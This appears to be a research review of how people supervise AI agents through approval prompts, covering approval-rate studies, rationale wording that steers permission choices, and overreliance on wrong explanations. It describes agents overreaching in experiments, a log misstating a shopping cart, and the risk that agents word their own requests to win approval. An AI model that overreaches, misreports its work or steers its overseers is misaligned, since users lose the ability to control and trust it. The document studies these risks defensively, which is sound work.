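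These are rough figures calculated from each group's pooled answers, and pooling tends to understate sensitivity when some people are much more cautious than others. The difference in $d'$ between the log and the Ledger is 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero because the standard error is about 0.27 even if every decision is treated as independent. The difference between the conventional prompt and the Ledger is 0.52, a little less than twice its standard error.

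### If one action in a hundred is harmful

Harmful requests will be much rarer in practice than in the experiment. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful and users approve actions at the same rates as the volunteers did, the log and the Ledger compare as follows.

| | Log | Ledger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped, of 100 | 68 | 76 | 8 more |
| Harmless actions refused, of 9,900 | 1,238 | 1,403 | 165 more |

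For each additional harmful action the Ledger stops, users refuse about 20 additional harmless ones. If each needless refusal wastes a minute, the Ledger saves time overall when the average harmful action would take more than about 20 minutes to fix.

Both differences are uncertain. Under the adjusted intervals, the Ledger could stop from 20 more harmful actions to four fewer, and users could refuse from about 1,080 more harmless actions to 740 fewer.

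The approval rates probably wouldn't hold either. People who almost never see a harmful request have good reason to lean towards approval, and few would keep using an agent if they were refusing one in seven of its harmless actions. If they approved 97% of harmless actions but could still tell harmful from harmless as well as before, they would approve about 73 of the 100 harmful actions with the conventional prompt, 61 with the log and 54 with the Ledger. The Ledger would still lead to the fewest approvals of harmful actions, with no more refusals of harmless ones than the other two, but users would approve more than twice as many harmful actions with it as its rate in the experiment suggests.

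Even that may be optimistic, because people who expect every request to be harmless may also stop reading. In Anthropic's test, 86% of professional testers approved the single dangerous command that each saw among routine ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend experiments that vary how often violations occur.

Companies could measure this with their own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals that contain a serious error among the real ones and using software to block any test action that staff approve.

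### What people approve when the description is plain

Yan studied people supervising an everyday assistant and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The preregistered experiment took place in August 2026, with 113 participants in the final analysis. They followed the assistant through one simulated day, in which it sorted an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport, and tidied the trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

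One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that the screening model referred to them. A third group set a rule in advance for each of Yan's four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information). Each rule let the assistant act automatically, required it to ask first, or never allowed the action.

All three groups saw the same short, plain descriptions, so the experiment shows what people approve when the text is easy to read, but not whether such descriptions help. The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each kind of overreach.

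| Description in the prompt | Approved every action themselves | Model screened actions | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm your flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance to your trip | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read your recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read your private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
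| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that you're going traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they clearly distinguished these from overreach rather than approving everything by reflex, even though they spent only about eight seconds on each decision. The airport call strongly affects their overall approval rate for overreach, which is 32.4% without it.

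Most of these descriptions make the effect clear enough. A reader who sees "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" knows what will happen and what it will cost. The two requests to read private data are exceptions, because they don't explain what the assistant will do with the messages or bank records afterwards. Someone might approve expecting a quick look at the travel budget, but feel differently if the assistant quoted a private message in the itinerary.

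The group with the screening model saw far fewer prompts, and seven of the ten they saw were for overreach. They also knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. This group still approved slightly more overreach than the people who decided everything, although rarer and more suspicious prompts might be expected to make people more careful. The difference is small enough to be chance, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show much about habituation. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that cutting the number of prompts will be enough on its own.

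### Rules set in advance

Standing rules can spare people these decisions, but participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was ready to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

Overall, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking for approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than screening by the model, but this difference wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan's preregistered predictions about the rules' advantages failed. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once setup was counted, and they didn't match people's earlier preferences better than the screening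 model did.

Some of the high approval rate in this group is a selection effect, because people who strongly objected to a kind of action could rule it out with "never" and so didn't see prompts for it. But selection can't explain the whole gap, since even counting the actions that rules blocked, 60.4% of overreach actions in this group went ahead, compared with 40.3% among people who decided each one.

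Yan can't identify what made the difference. People who have just set rules may feel that they have already dealt with the dangerous cases and relax. The rules may also have been too broad, since a ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted. Overly broad rules can't explain the choices about private information, where every action in the simulated day was overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule, though they had to choose before they knew which actions would come up.

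Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the group with rules, because it had fewer completed sessions. The later participants could have differed from the earlier ones in ways that affected the comparison. Among the initial, randomised participants alone, the result was similar, with rules blocking 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action. However, only 16 people in that analysis had set rules, and the interval runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

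Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, and no rating differed reliably between the group with rules and the others. A company that evaluated its prompts by asking users whether they felt in control would therefore have missed the difference in what the assistant did.

### Changing the options instead of the explanation

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, changed what people could choose. An "Always Allow" button for an email tool covers every later message, regardless of recipient or attachments. Their system, ConLeash, offers narrower permissions, such as searching files only within the sales folder, and prompts the user again when the agent goes beyond them.

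Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". In four of the six tasks, the agent did what the user had requested and then took actions the user hadn't requested. In one of these, it emailed a project update to colleagues at Acme and then sent confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

Participants granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash could then allow 41.9% of the agent's tool calls without prompting participants. Because the permissions had limits, this is a good result for anyone worried about the number of prompts.

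It is less clear whether it made people safer. Li and colleagues argue that it did, because the user gets a new chance to object whenever the agent crosses a boundary. But a new prompt prevents an unsafe action only if the user refuses, and they don't report how often participants did, so the result can't be compared with the unsafe approval rates in the other experiments.

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. On a five-point scale, participants' median rating of how well they understood what they were authorising rose from 4 to 5, and their confidence that the agent would stay within the permission rose from 3 to 5. These are opinions from a small group, and a researcher was on a video call with them throughout, which may have made them both more careful and more polite. Yan's results are also a reason not to treat a feeling of control as evidence of protection.

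The options in a prompt also inform users. For example, a button that limits a permission to the sales folder shows what the permission covers, much as a short explanation would. ConLeash changed both what people read and what they could choose, so its results can't be attributed to either change alone.

### Is it a mistake to approve a useful extra?

Experimenters have to decide which approvals to count as wrong. Hossain and colleagues count approval of an action that breaks a restriction the user has stated. Yan counts approval of an action that goes beyond the assigned task, even if the action might be useful. Li and colleagues look for actions that exceed an earlier permission, but the user may legitimately respond by widening that permission.

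Yan's standard is the most open to dispute. Suppose someone asks an assistant to get her to the airport, and it offers to buy a $25 lounge pass. She hadn't thought of it, likes the idea and clicks "Allow". It seems odd to call this a failure of oversight, since the prompt exists to let her make that decision. Yan also told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. Their choices look fairly sensible as preferences, with high approval for a harmless phone call and low approval for announcing online that the user is away from home.

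On the other hand, people may approve things they don't want. Before the simulated day, participants said which actions an assistant should take automatically, ask about first or never take. In the group that set rules, participants received 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they themselves had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have reconsidered after seeing the details, since a vague question about buying unrequested extras is easier to reject than a particular $12 insurance policy. Others may have gone along because the assistant had already proposed the action and they wanted to get on with the day. Yan's data can't separate these explanations. Participants also weren't spending their own money or exposing their own messages, so agreeing carried little risk.

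The same doubt applies to real products that learn from what users approve. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems shouldn't treat them as stable preferences. They also recommend distinguishing what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

At the end of Yan's experiment, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". The paper doesn't report their answers, which would show how many people regretted an approval.

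The approvals that matter most for judging a consequence explanation are those the user would withdraw if she properly understood the effect. By that standard, Yan's participants wrongly approved overreach at most 40.3% of the time when they decided every action, and possibly much less often. The Ledger experiment gives stronger evidence of wrong approvals because each harmful request contradicted an explicit instruction. But the volunteers were enforcing somebody else's restriction, and a real user might decide to let the auditor have the raw rows after all.

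### No test of the wording alone

Searches of research preprints up to early October 2026 found no experiment that varied only the wording of an agent's approval prompt and measured what people then allowed. Yan leaves such an experiment for future work. Salerno and colleagues found no earlier study of how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents as they arise.

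Some experiments come close to testing whether plain-language explanations of consequences change what users decide. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a notice at the start, a constant reminder and an alert that interrupted the work, but these warnings differed in form and timing, and the main measure was whether people noticed anything wrong with the agent's output. Felt and colleagues found that changing only the text of Chrome's connection warning had almost no effect on what people did, but they studied a browser warning rather than an agent's request for approval.

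*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested different wording on AI models rather than people. The researchers told models that operate phones to check whether a task required a permission before granting it. This short instruction greatly reduced unnecessary grants by the more permissive models. Two of the four models still granted most of the permissions they needed, but the other two also granted fewer legitimate ones. A stricter set of steps nearly eliminated unnecessary grants but also substantially reduced legitimate ones. People may react differently, but the result shows that new wording can make a decision-maker more cautious without improving its judgement.

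A proper test with people would be fairly simple to design. Everyone would see the same actions, layout and buttons, but each person would be randomly assigned prompts that showed the command alone, a description of the action, or a sentence about its consequences. To keep harm rare, each person would see one harmful request among many routine ones. Detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 45% would then take about 390 people per version, or 1,170 in all, slightly more than the 1,053 testers Anthropic paid for its experiment.

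## How wording steers the answer: reasons, benefits and losses

Users can answer two prompts differently even when both describe the same action truthfully. Wording informs users if it helps them tell wanted actions from unwanted ones (sensitivity). It steers them if it makes one answer more likely regardless of the action (bias).

Most of the evidence comes from phones, where app developers can add their own sentence to a permission request. These rationales explain why an app wants the camera, for example, but not what will happen to the pictures. Developers usually want the user to say yes, so their rationales are a useful comparison for text that an agent writes about its own request. None of the experiments below involved agents, so this section's conclusions about agents are inferences.

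### Whether any reason will do

Soon after Apple let developers add reasons to iPhone permission requests, Tan and colleagues (2014) showed 772 smartphone users requests for six kinds of resource, including location, some with a reason and some without. According to *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026), people approved more requests when there was a reason, whatever the reason said. If that is right, the reasons steered people more than they informed them, because a useless reason shouldn't make a request more acceptable.

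Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, also found that reasons increased approval. They built working imitations of 30 Android apps and gave 473 people a goal to pursue in each app they tried, such as holding a conference call. Every participant saw four permission requests, two as soon as the app opened and two when the app needed the resource. In each pair, one request followed a dialog that gave a reason. Each reason began "This app requires access to your" camera or contacts, followed by a specific purpose.

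Without a rationale, a typical participant had a 74% chance of approving a request made at launch. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that adding the rationale raised this to about 89%. For requests made at the moment of need, approval rose from about 81% to 92%. With the rationale, participants also felt better informed and found the purpose clearer, especially at launch, when they had less other information to go on.

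These rationales contained real information, so the increase in approval may have been partly justified. But the experiment included no requests that participants ought to refuse, so it's impossible to tell how much of the effect was steering. When the researchers asked what the rationale had said, only 49% of the answers were even partly right, which suggests that many people took in little of the text. The rationales still increased approval among participants who remembered at least one, so the effect wasn't limited to people who had ignored them.

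Although 57% of participants knew that the app's developer had supplied the rationale, 37% thought it came from the phone's operating system. This second group may have trusted a developer's sales pitch as if it came from a neutral party.

The most recent experiment found no such effect. Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, asked 2,579 American Android users to respond to pictures of location requests from three imaginary apps. Some requests gave no reason, some said only that the app needed location "for app functionality", some gave a fuller reason, and some mentioned advertising.

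| App | Its need for location | Users who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | None for its main purpose | 42.9% |
| Local news | Approximate location is enough | 16.9% |
| Ride share | Precise location helps | 2.4% |

Refusal rates varied widely with the type of app, but the reasons had no measurable effect. For the wallpaper app, 40.9% refused when there was no reason, 43.9% when the reason was uninformative and 42.1% when it mentioned advertising. Only 32% of participants could identify the last reason they had seen or, in the control group, correctly say that there hadn't been one. Even among those who could, the reasons had no detectable effect.

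People evidently judged these requests by what they already knew about such apps. That helped in some cases. Of those who shared their location, 91% gave the ride-share app their precise position, while 71% gave the news app only an approximate one. But 57% shared their location with a wallpaper app that had no need for it, and a statement that the app would use it for advertising didn't deter them.

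Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, apparently describe the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a second failure to find an effect. They also surveyed 323 Android developers, most of whom supported a rule requiring apps to give a reason. Many expected the rule to make users grant access more often, but developers also worried that some apps would give dishonest reasons.

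Several differences could explain the conflict with the earlier results. In the 2021 experiment, the rationale appeared in its own dialog and was hard to miss, whereas in the Google experiment it was a few lines inside the request. The 2021 participants also saw requests with and without rationales, so a missing one may have looked suspicious. Almost everyone lets a ride-share app see their location, so a reason could not raise approval much. The evidence suggests that a reason can raise approval even if it isn't a good one, but that it doesn't always do so.

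### The phrases that moved approval

In 2025, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, in *The Power of Words*, took rationales apart to find out which phrases matter. They searched thousands of popular Android apps for rationales, then classified 720 sentences and 428 screenshots by hand. They found a small set of recurring parts:

- **Function.** Of the sentences, 58% named a specific feature, such as finding nearby gas stations. Another 12% were vague ("to work correctly"), and 30% gave no purpose at all.
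- **Gain or loss.** A positive sentence states what permission makes possible, and a negative one states what won't work without it. The positive form was far more common, at 79%.
- **Perspective.** A sentence can tell the user to act ("Please allow"), speak for the app ("We need") or avoid both ("Permission is needed"). Some sentences combined these.
- **Extras.** A few rationales promised not to misuse the data, pointed out that the user could change the setting later, offered an alternative or linked to more information. Each of these appeared in 6% of the screenshots or fewer.

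The surrounding design often favoured approval too. More than half the screenshots had only one button, which usually led to the permission request. In 19% of the screenshots, the "yes" button was more prominent than the "no" button.

The researchers then combined these parts into 320 rationales and showed each of 960 people four of them, one for each of the camera, location, microphone and storage. Participants imagined that they had just installed the app, chose "Allow" or "Deny", and rated their decision on a seven-point scale.

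The plainest rationale took the form "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly." Based on the published estimates, a typical participant would approve a request with this rationale about 64% of the time. The table shows how each change, made on its own, would affect that rate.

| Change to the plainest rationale | Approval | How users judged their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" | 72% | Better informed, more in control |
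| Add "You can change permissions from device settings anytime" | 69% | More in control |
| Name a specific function | 66% (could be chance) | Better informed, more satisfied |
| Add a pointer to the privacy policy | 65% (could be chance) | Slightly better informed |
| State the gain instead of the loss | 64% (no real change) | Less satisfied |
| Speak for the app, with "We would like" | 56% | No reliable difference |

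The two additions that reliably raised approval are both reassurances. The first, a promise, would be valuable information if true, but participants could not check it. Elbitar and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the promise as a sign of openness, or wrongly believed that app stores screen out false ones. They recommend that developers make the promise only if they keep it, and that stores verify it.

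The second reassurance, that users can change a phone's permissions later, is the clearer case of steering. It is true for good and bad apps alike, so it can't help a user tell them apart, yet it raised the odds of approval by 28%. The researchers cite other studies in which users rarely went back to change their settings.

By contrast, naming the function, which tells users something about the request, had no reliable effect on their choice. In *The power of words*, an article from the researchers' own institute, Theobald (2025) tells developers to expect more approvals if they give a specific rationale, but the paper's estimate is too uncertain to support that. Naming a specific function did strengthen people's feeling that they had made an informed decision, but so did the pointer to the privacy policy, which added no information. The privacy policy result was only just statistically significant,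 and one or two of the 36 wording effects the researchers tested would be expected to reach significance by chance.

"We would like" lowered approval compared with "Permission is needed", but speaking for the app may matter more than being polite, because the blunter "We need" had nearly the same estimate (58%, against 56% for "We would like"). The researchers suspect that polite language makes a permission sound optional, and the 2010 experiment by Böhme and Köpsell also found that polite requests reduced consent. If "We would like" does remind people that they can refuse, it lowers approval by making a real option more obvious.

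The paper opens with two requests for the camera, which show how these small effects add up. One is "We would like access to your camera for the app to work correctly." The other asks for access, warns that the app can't scan documents without it, and promises that no personal data leaves the phone. By the estimates, about 56% of users would approve the first and 71% the second. The promise accounts for more than half of that gap, and the information about scanning for less than a fifth.

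These effects are still modest. Wording, privacy concerns and past experience together explained only about 5% of the variation in people's decisions. Theobald also quotes Elbitar's caution that participants only imagined using an app and might decide differently under time pressure.

### Gains and losses

In the 2025 experiment, describing a gain rather than a loss in the rationale made no difference to approval. Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2023) studied this more directly in *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour*. They treat such framing as a possible dark pattern, a design that pushes users towards a choice that suits the company. They gave 848 people permission requests with positive, negative or neutral framing and asked whether they would accept, how trustworthy the request seemed and how well informed they felt.

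Framing affected people's choices only for requests that they couldn't easily understand. For those requests, negative framing made people more likely to share their data. Positive framing unexpectedly made them less likely to share it, and the researchers suggest that an advertised benefit may have made people suspicious.

This could explain why the 2025 experiment found no effect, since most people can see why scanning a document requires a camera. The explanation is incomplete, because half the rationales were vague, and the researchers found no sign that framing mattered more when combined with particular phrases. But the result fits the Google experiment, in which people ignored the reasons and relied on what they knew about each type of app. Wording seems to influence users most when they have little else to judge by.

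This pattern is worrying for agents. A user can usually judge `npm test` or a request to email a colleague without help, but she relies much more on the text when the agent proposes an unfamiliar script or a change to an account's access settings. A wrong decision in those cases is also likely to have serious consequences.

### The trust that comes from offering a summary

A plain-language text can affect users before they read it. Terry College of Business' *Do you trust me now?* describes five studies in which Tari Dagogo-Jack and Tim Samples of the University of Georgia tested this with terms-of-use contracts. The average social media contract has 6,712 words of legal language, and some companies now put short summaries beside the clauses. The researchers showed people contracts with and without such summaries, then asked how well they understood the terms, how much they trusted the company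 and how comfortable they would be sharing personal information.

People trusted companies more, and were more willing to share data with them, when the companies summarised their terms. According to Dagogo-Jack, this is partly because most companies don't make their terms easy to read, so one that does seems to be on the customer's side. But a summary also lets people see what they are agreeing to. If it says that the company can use their data however it wants and that they have no legal recourse, they have good reason to trust the company less.

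When the terms are bad, the two effects oppose each other, and which one is stronger presumably depends on how many people read the summary. Someone who reads it gets both the friendly gesture and the bad news, while someone who only notices it gets just the gesture. The researchers warn of "privacy washing", in which a company uses friendly summaries to look trustworthy without changing what it does.

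An agent's approval prompt could have the same problem. A user who sees an explanation above the buttons every time may come to feel that the product is looking after her, and so approve more readily. If she has also become so used to the explanations that she no longer reads them, she could be less protected than if the prompt showed only the command. This is speculative, but a company could test it by checking whether users approve more planted harmful actions when the prompt includes an uninformative explanation.

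### One agent request in three wordings

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to put together last year's travel expenses. The agent proposes to connect her mailbox to ReceiptBox, an outside service that finds receipts in email. The prompt could truthfully describe what she gains by approving, what she loses by refusing, or what will change.

| Wording | Text | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
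| Gain | "Connect your email to collect all of last year's receipts in one go." | Who will read the email, how much of it and for how long |
| Loss | "Without access to your email, ReceiptBox can't complete your expense claim." | The same, and any other way to get the receipts |
| Change | "ReceiptBox, an outside company, will be able to read all 31,000 messages in your mailbox, and new ones, until you disconnect it." | Why the agent proposes it |

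The phone experiments don't reliably predict how approval would differ between these versions. If the findings of Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues carried over, users who didn't understand what connecting a mailbox involves would approve the loss version most often, and the gain version might make some of them suspicious, but neither reaction would have anything to do with the 31,000 messages.

Loss wording can also mislead users about an agent's alternatives. On a phone, "Without this permission, you cannot scan your documents" is usually true, because the operating system blocks the app from using the camera. But an agent that can't use one method can often use another. Here it could search the mailbox itself and pass on only the receipts. The sentence about ReceiptBox is accurate, but a user will probably read it as "approve this or do without your expense claim", which is false.

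Some reassurances also become much weaker. "You can disconnect ReceiptBox anytime" resembles the sentence about device settings that raised approval in the 2025 experiment. Disconnecting the service would stop it reading new messages but wouldn't recover anything it had already copied. Being able to change the agent's permissions afterwards helps even less with a deletion or a payment.

A rough calculation shows why general reassurance is more dangerous than it looks. The promise not to misuse data raised the odds of approval by 43%. Among Yan's participants who decided on every action, approval was 40.3% for overreach and 94.1% for necessary actions. If some reassuring phrase raised the odds by 43% for both, approval of overreach would rise to about 49%, while approval of necessary actions would rise only to about 96%. People already approve nearly everything they want, so a push towards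 "yes" mostly affects the actions they would otherwise refuse. (Nobody knows whether the effect would be this large for agents.)

### Whether an agent should argue for its own request

There is a good case that an agent shouldn't frame its own approval request. It proposed the action to finish its task, and approval lets it continue. If developers train agents on how often they complete tasks, training may favour whatever wording gets approved, even if nobody intended that. Letting the agent write the request is like letting a salesperson write the warning label, except that the agent can also change the wording for each user.

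Agents' text is also harder to check than app developers' text. A developer writes one rationale for all users, so an app store can compare it with what the app does, as Elbitar and colleagues recommend. An agent can write a different sentence for each request, perhaps using what the user has told it about a deadline or a demanding boss, and no reviewer will see that sentence before the user does.

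Any wording frames the action in some way. "Deletes 400 old files" and "Frees 2 GB of space" can describe the same command, and leaving out the benefit steers users towards refusing. Chrome's redesigned warning was meant to favour one answer, which made sense because there were grounds for suspicion. Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so making them all sound ominous would lead users to refuse useful work or switch the prompts off.

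Users also need the reason to judge the request. A user who reads in a prompt that an outside company will read her email, with no mention of the receipts, has to guess whether this is related to what she asked for. Most of the users Salerno and colleagues surveyed cared whether a request fit the task, and a reason helps people judge that. In the 2021 phone experiment, rationales made the purpose of a request clearer, whatever their other effects.

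Both arguments are right about different parts of the text. The user needs the reason for the action, and often only the agent can give it. She doesn't need the agent to describe the effects, predict what will go wrong if she refuses, or promise that the action is safe. Separate software can often describe the effects, phrasing harmful and harmless actions the same way. So the agent should supply the reason, placed where the user can see that it came from the agent, and the rest of the prompt should come from other sources where possible.

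Labeling the source of a rationale matters because of the 37% who thought a developer's rationale came from the operating system. Elbitar and colleagues suggest introducing the rationale with the app's name, as in "ScannerApp says:". An approval prompt could similarly use "Agent's reason:". Users would then know that the claim is the agent's, though it could still be false.

### What a neutral wording would contain

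No wording is neutral in the sense of having no influence. A more practical standard is that the prompt's form should stay the same from one action to the next, so that only the facts about the action can change the user's mind. A prompt for the expense claim might read:

> ReceiptBox, an outside company, will be able to read all 31,000 messages in your mailbox and any that arrive later, until you disconnect it. Disconnecting won't delete copies it has already made. If you refuse, the agent can find the receipts itself and send only those. The agent's reason for the request is to collect last year's travel receipts for your expense claim.

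The prompt starts with what will change: who gets access, to what, and for how long. It then lists what the user can and can't undo about this specific action, rather than giving a general reassurance. The line about refusing describes a real alternative. If the software can't confirm that one exists, it should omit the line, because a guess could push the user toward approving or refusing. The reason comes last, in one factual sentence about the task.

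The prompt also leaves out "please", "we need", any promise that ReceiptBox is trustworthy, and any deadline. If somebody has verified a relevant safeguard, such as a contract that forbids ReceiptBox from keeping the messages, the prompt could include it and name whoever checked. It should leave out unverified promises, because people in the 2025 experiment responded to a promise that had no evidence behind it.

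Fixed fields like these resemble a tool that Elbitar and colleagues propose for phones, which would let developers assemble rationales from standard parts. The researchers judged phrases partly by whether they made people feel informed, satisfied and in control, and by that measure even an uninformative pointer to a privacy policy helped somewhat. Designers of agent approval prompts would need a different aim, and would do better to keep a phrase only if it widens the gap between approval rates for wanted and unwanted actions.

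For a routine command such as `npm test`, the first field alone would be enough. Where space is short, designers should usually cut the agent's reason and keep the consequence, since the user already knows what she asked for and is less likely to know what the action will change. They should keep the reason when the action has no obvious link to the task, because without it she couldn't tell a sensible detour from overreach.

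## What happens when the explanation is wrong or incomplete

An agent might misread the tilde in `rm -rf ~` and describe the command as "Deletes the leftover ~ folder". A user who reads that description carefully may be more likely to approve than one who sees only the command, because an unfamiliar command with no explanation might make a user pause.

Overreliance means accepting a system's output or account when it is wrong. It doesn't require any special faith in the agent. A summary saves people the effort of inspecting what it describes, so a false summary hides the problem from them.

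An incomplete explanation can do as much damage as a wrong one. "Cancels Thursday's meeting" is true even if the tool also emails forty people about the cancellation. Omissions are probably harder to catch than falsehoods, since a user who checks the explanation will find no errors in it.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied 1,626 people who made decisions with help from an AI. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the answer. The systems were much simpler than today's agents and only gave advice, so the results apply to approval prompts by analogy.

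The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly wouldn't be the best strategy. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, 88%. The explanations didn't reliably improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

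For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In signal detection terms, the explanations mostly made people more likely to accept the AI's answer (a shift in bias) without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity).

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to distrust the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes. An agent's user can learn this only if she finds out that an explanation was false, which may happen weeks later or never.

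Among participants who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some just used the highlighted words to read faster.

These explanations argued for the AI's answer, so they resemble an agent's rationale more than a statement of consequences. I therefore expect the results to apply best to agent-written explanations.

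### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without help, so it makes sense that people often skipped the check.

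They tested this account in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI, which was again not an agent. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, and the AI suggested an exit that was correct 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no reliable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which measured 50 squares by 50. Following a coloured line until it hits a wall is much quicker than searching a maze of that size.

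Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same route, but participants had to trace it through the maze step by step. In medium mazes, these directions didn't reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

The time and effort a person needs to check whether a statement is true is its verification cost. A rough inequality shows when a check is worth making:

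$$p\,d\,L > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the explanation hides a harmful action, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal it, $L$ is the time the damage would cost and $C$ is the time the check takes. If one explanation in 1,000 hides ten hours' worth of damage, and a check catches 90% of such cases, then checking is worth up to 32 seconds. That is plenty of time to glance at a folder's full path, but not to read an unfamiliar script. (Nobody does this sum at the keyboard, and users don't know $p$. The numbers are invented.)

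If better software reduces $p$ to one in 10,000, the same check is worth only about three seconds. People therefore have the least reason to check the most reliable explanations, and so have the least practice at checking when one of them is false. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this kind of problem to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

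The mazes were also a favourable case, because everything a participant needed to detect the error was on the screen. An approval prompt for `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does, so the user can't tell from the prompt whether the explanation is wrong.

### Quicker checks and more confident mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from recent agents. It reports three small studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second and third studies, participants reviewed finished tasks rather than approving actions in advance, but they faced the similar problem of deciding whether to believe an account of what the agent had done.

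In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves, with its ordinary record of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent hadn't found the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, and believed it, although the cart in the browser held two.

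The final study compared this ordinary record with a new interface that added a short summary of the agent's path, a list of the task's requirements, and a list of the agent's assumptions. The interface marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. The agent ran on GPT-5, which the researchers describe as state of the art at the time of the study.

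Each participant judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong. The published averages imply the counts in the table.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
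| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose slightly, only because participants rejected fewer right answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. The time participants took to catch wrong answers fell by 0.65. Their confidence rose by 0.56 overall, and rose most, by 0.85, when they accepted a wrong answer.

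These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for overall confidence runs from -1.19 to 2.51, and the one for misplaced confidence barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. The pattern is still worrying, because a user who feels surer of a false account has less reason to check it.

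The check marks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own record, so when the record falsely listed a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check mark beside it. Some participants were therefore, in effect, reading false explanations.

Most participants didn't use the short summary of the agent's path. They relied more on the requirements, which told them what to look for. This gives designers a small reason to doubt that users will rely mainly on a sentence or two of plain prose, although a crowded review screen has much more to distract them than a prompt with one sentence above two buttons.

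### Noticing that an agent is misleading

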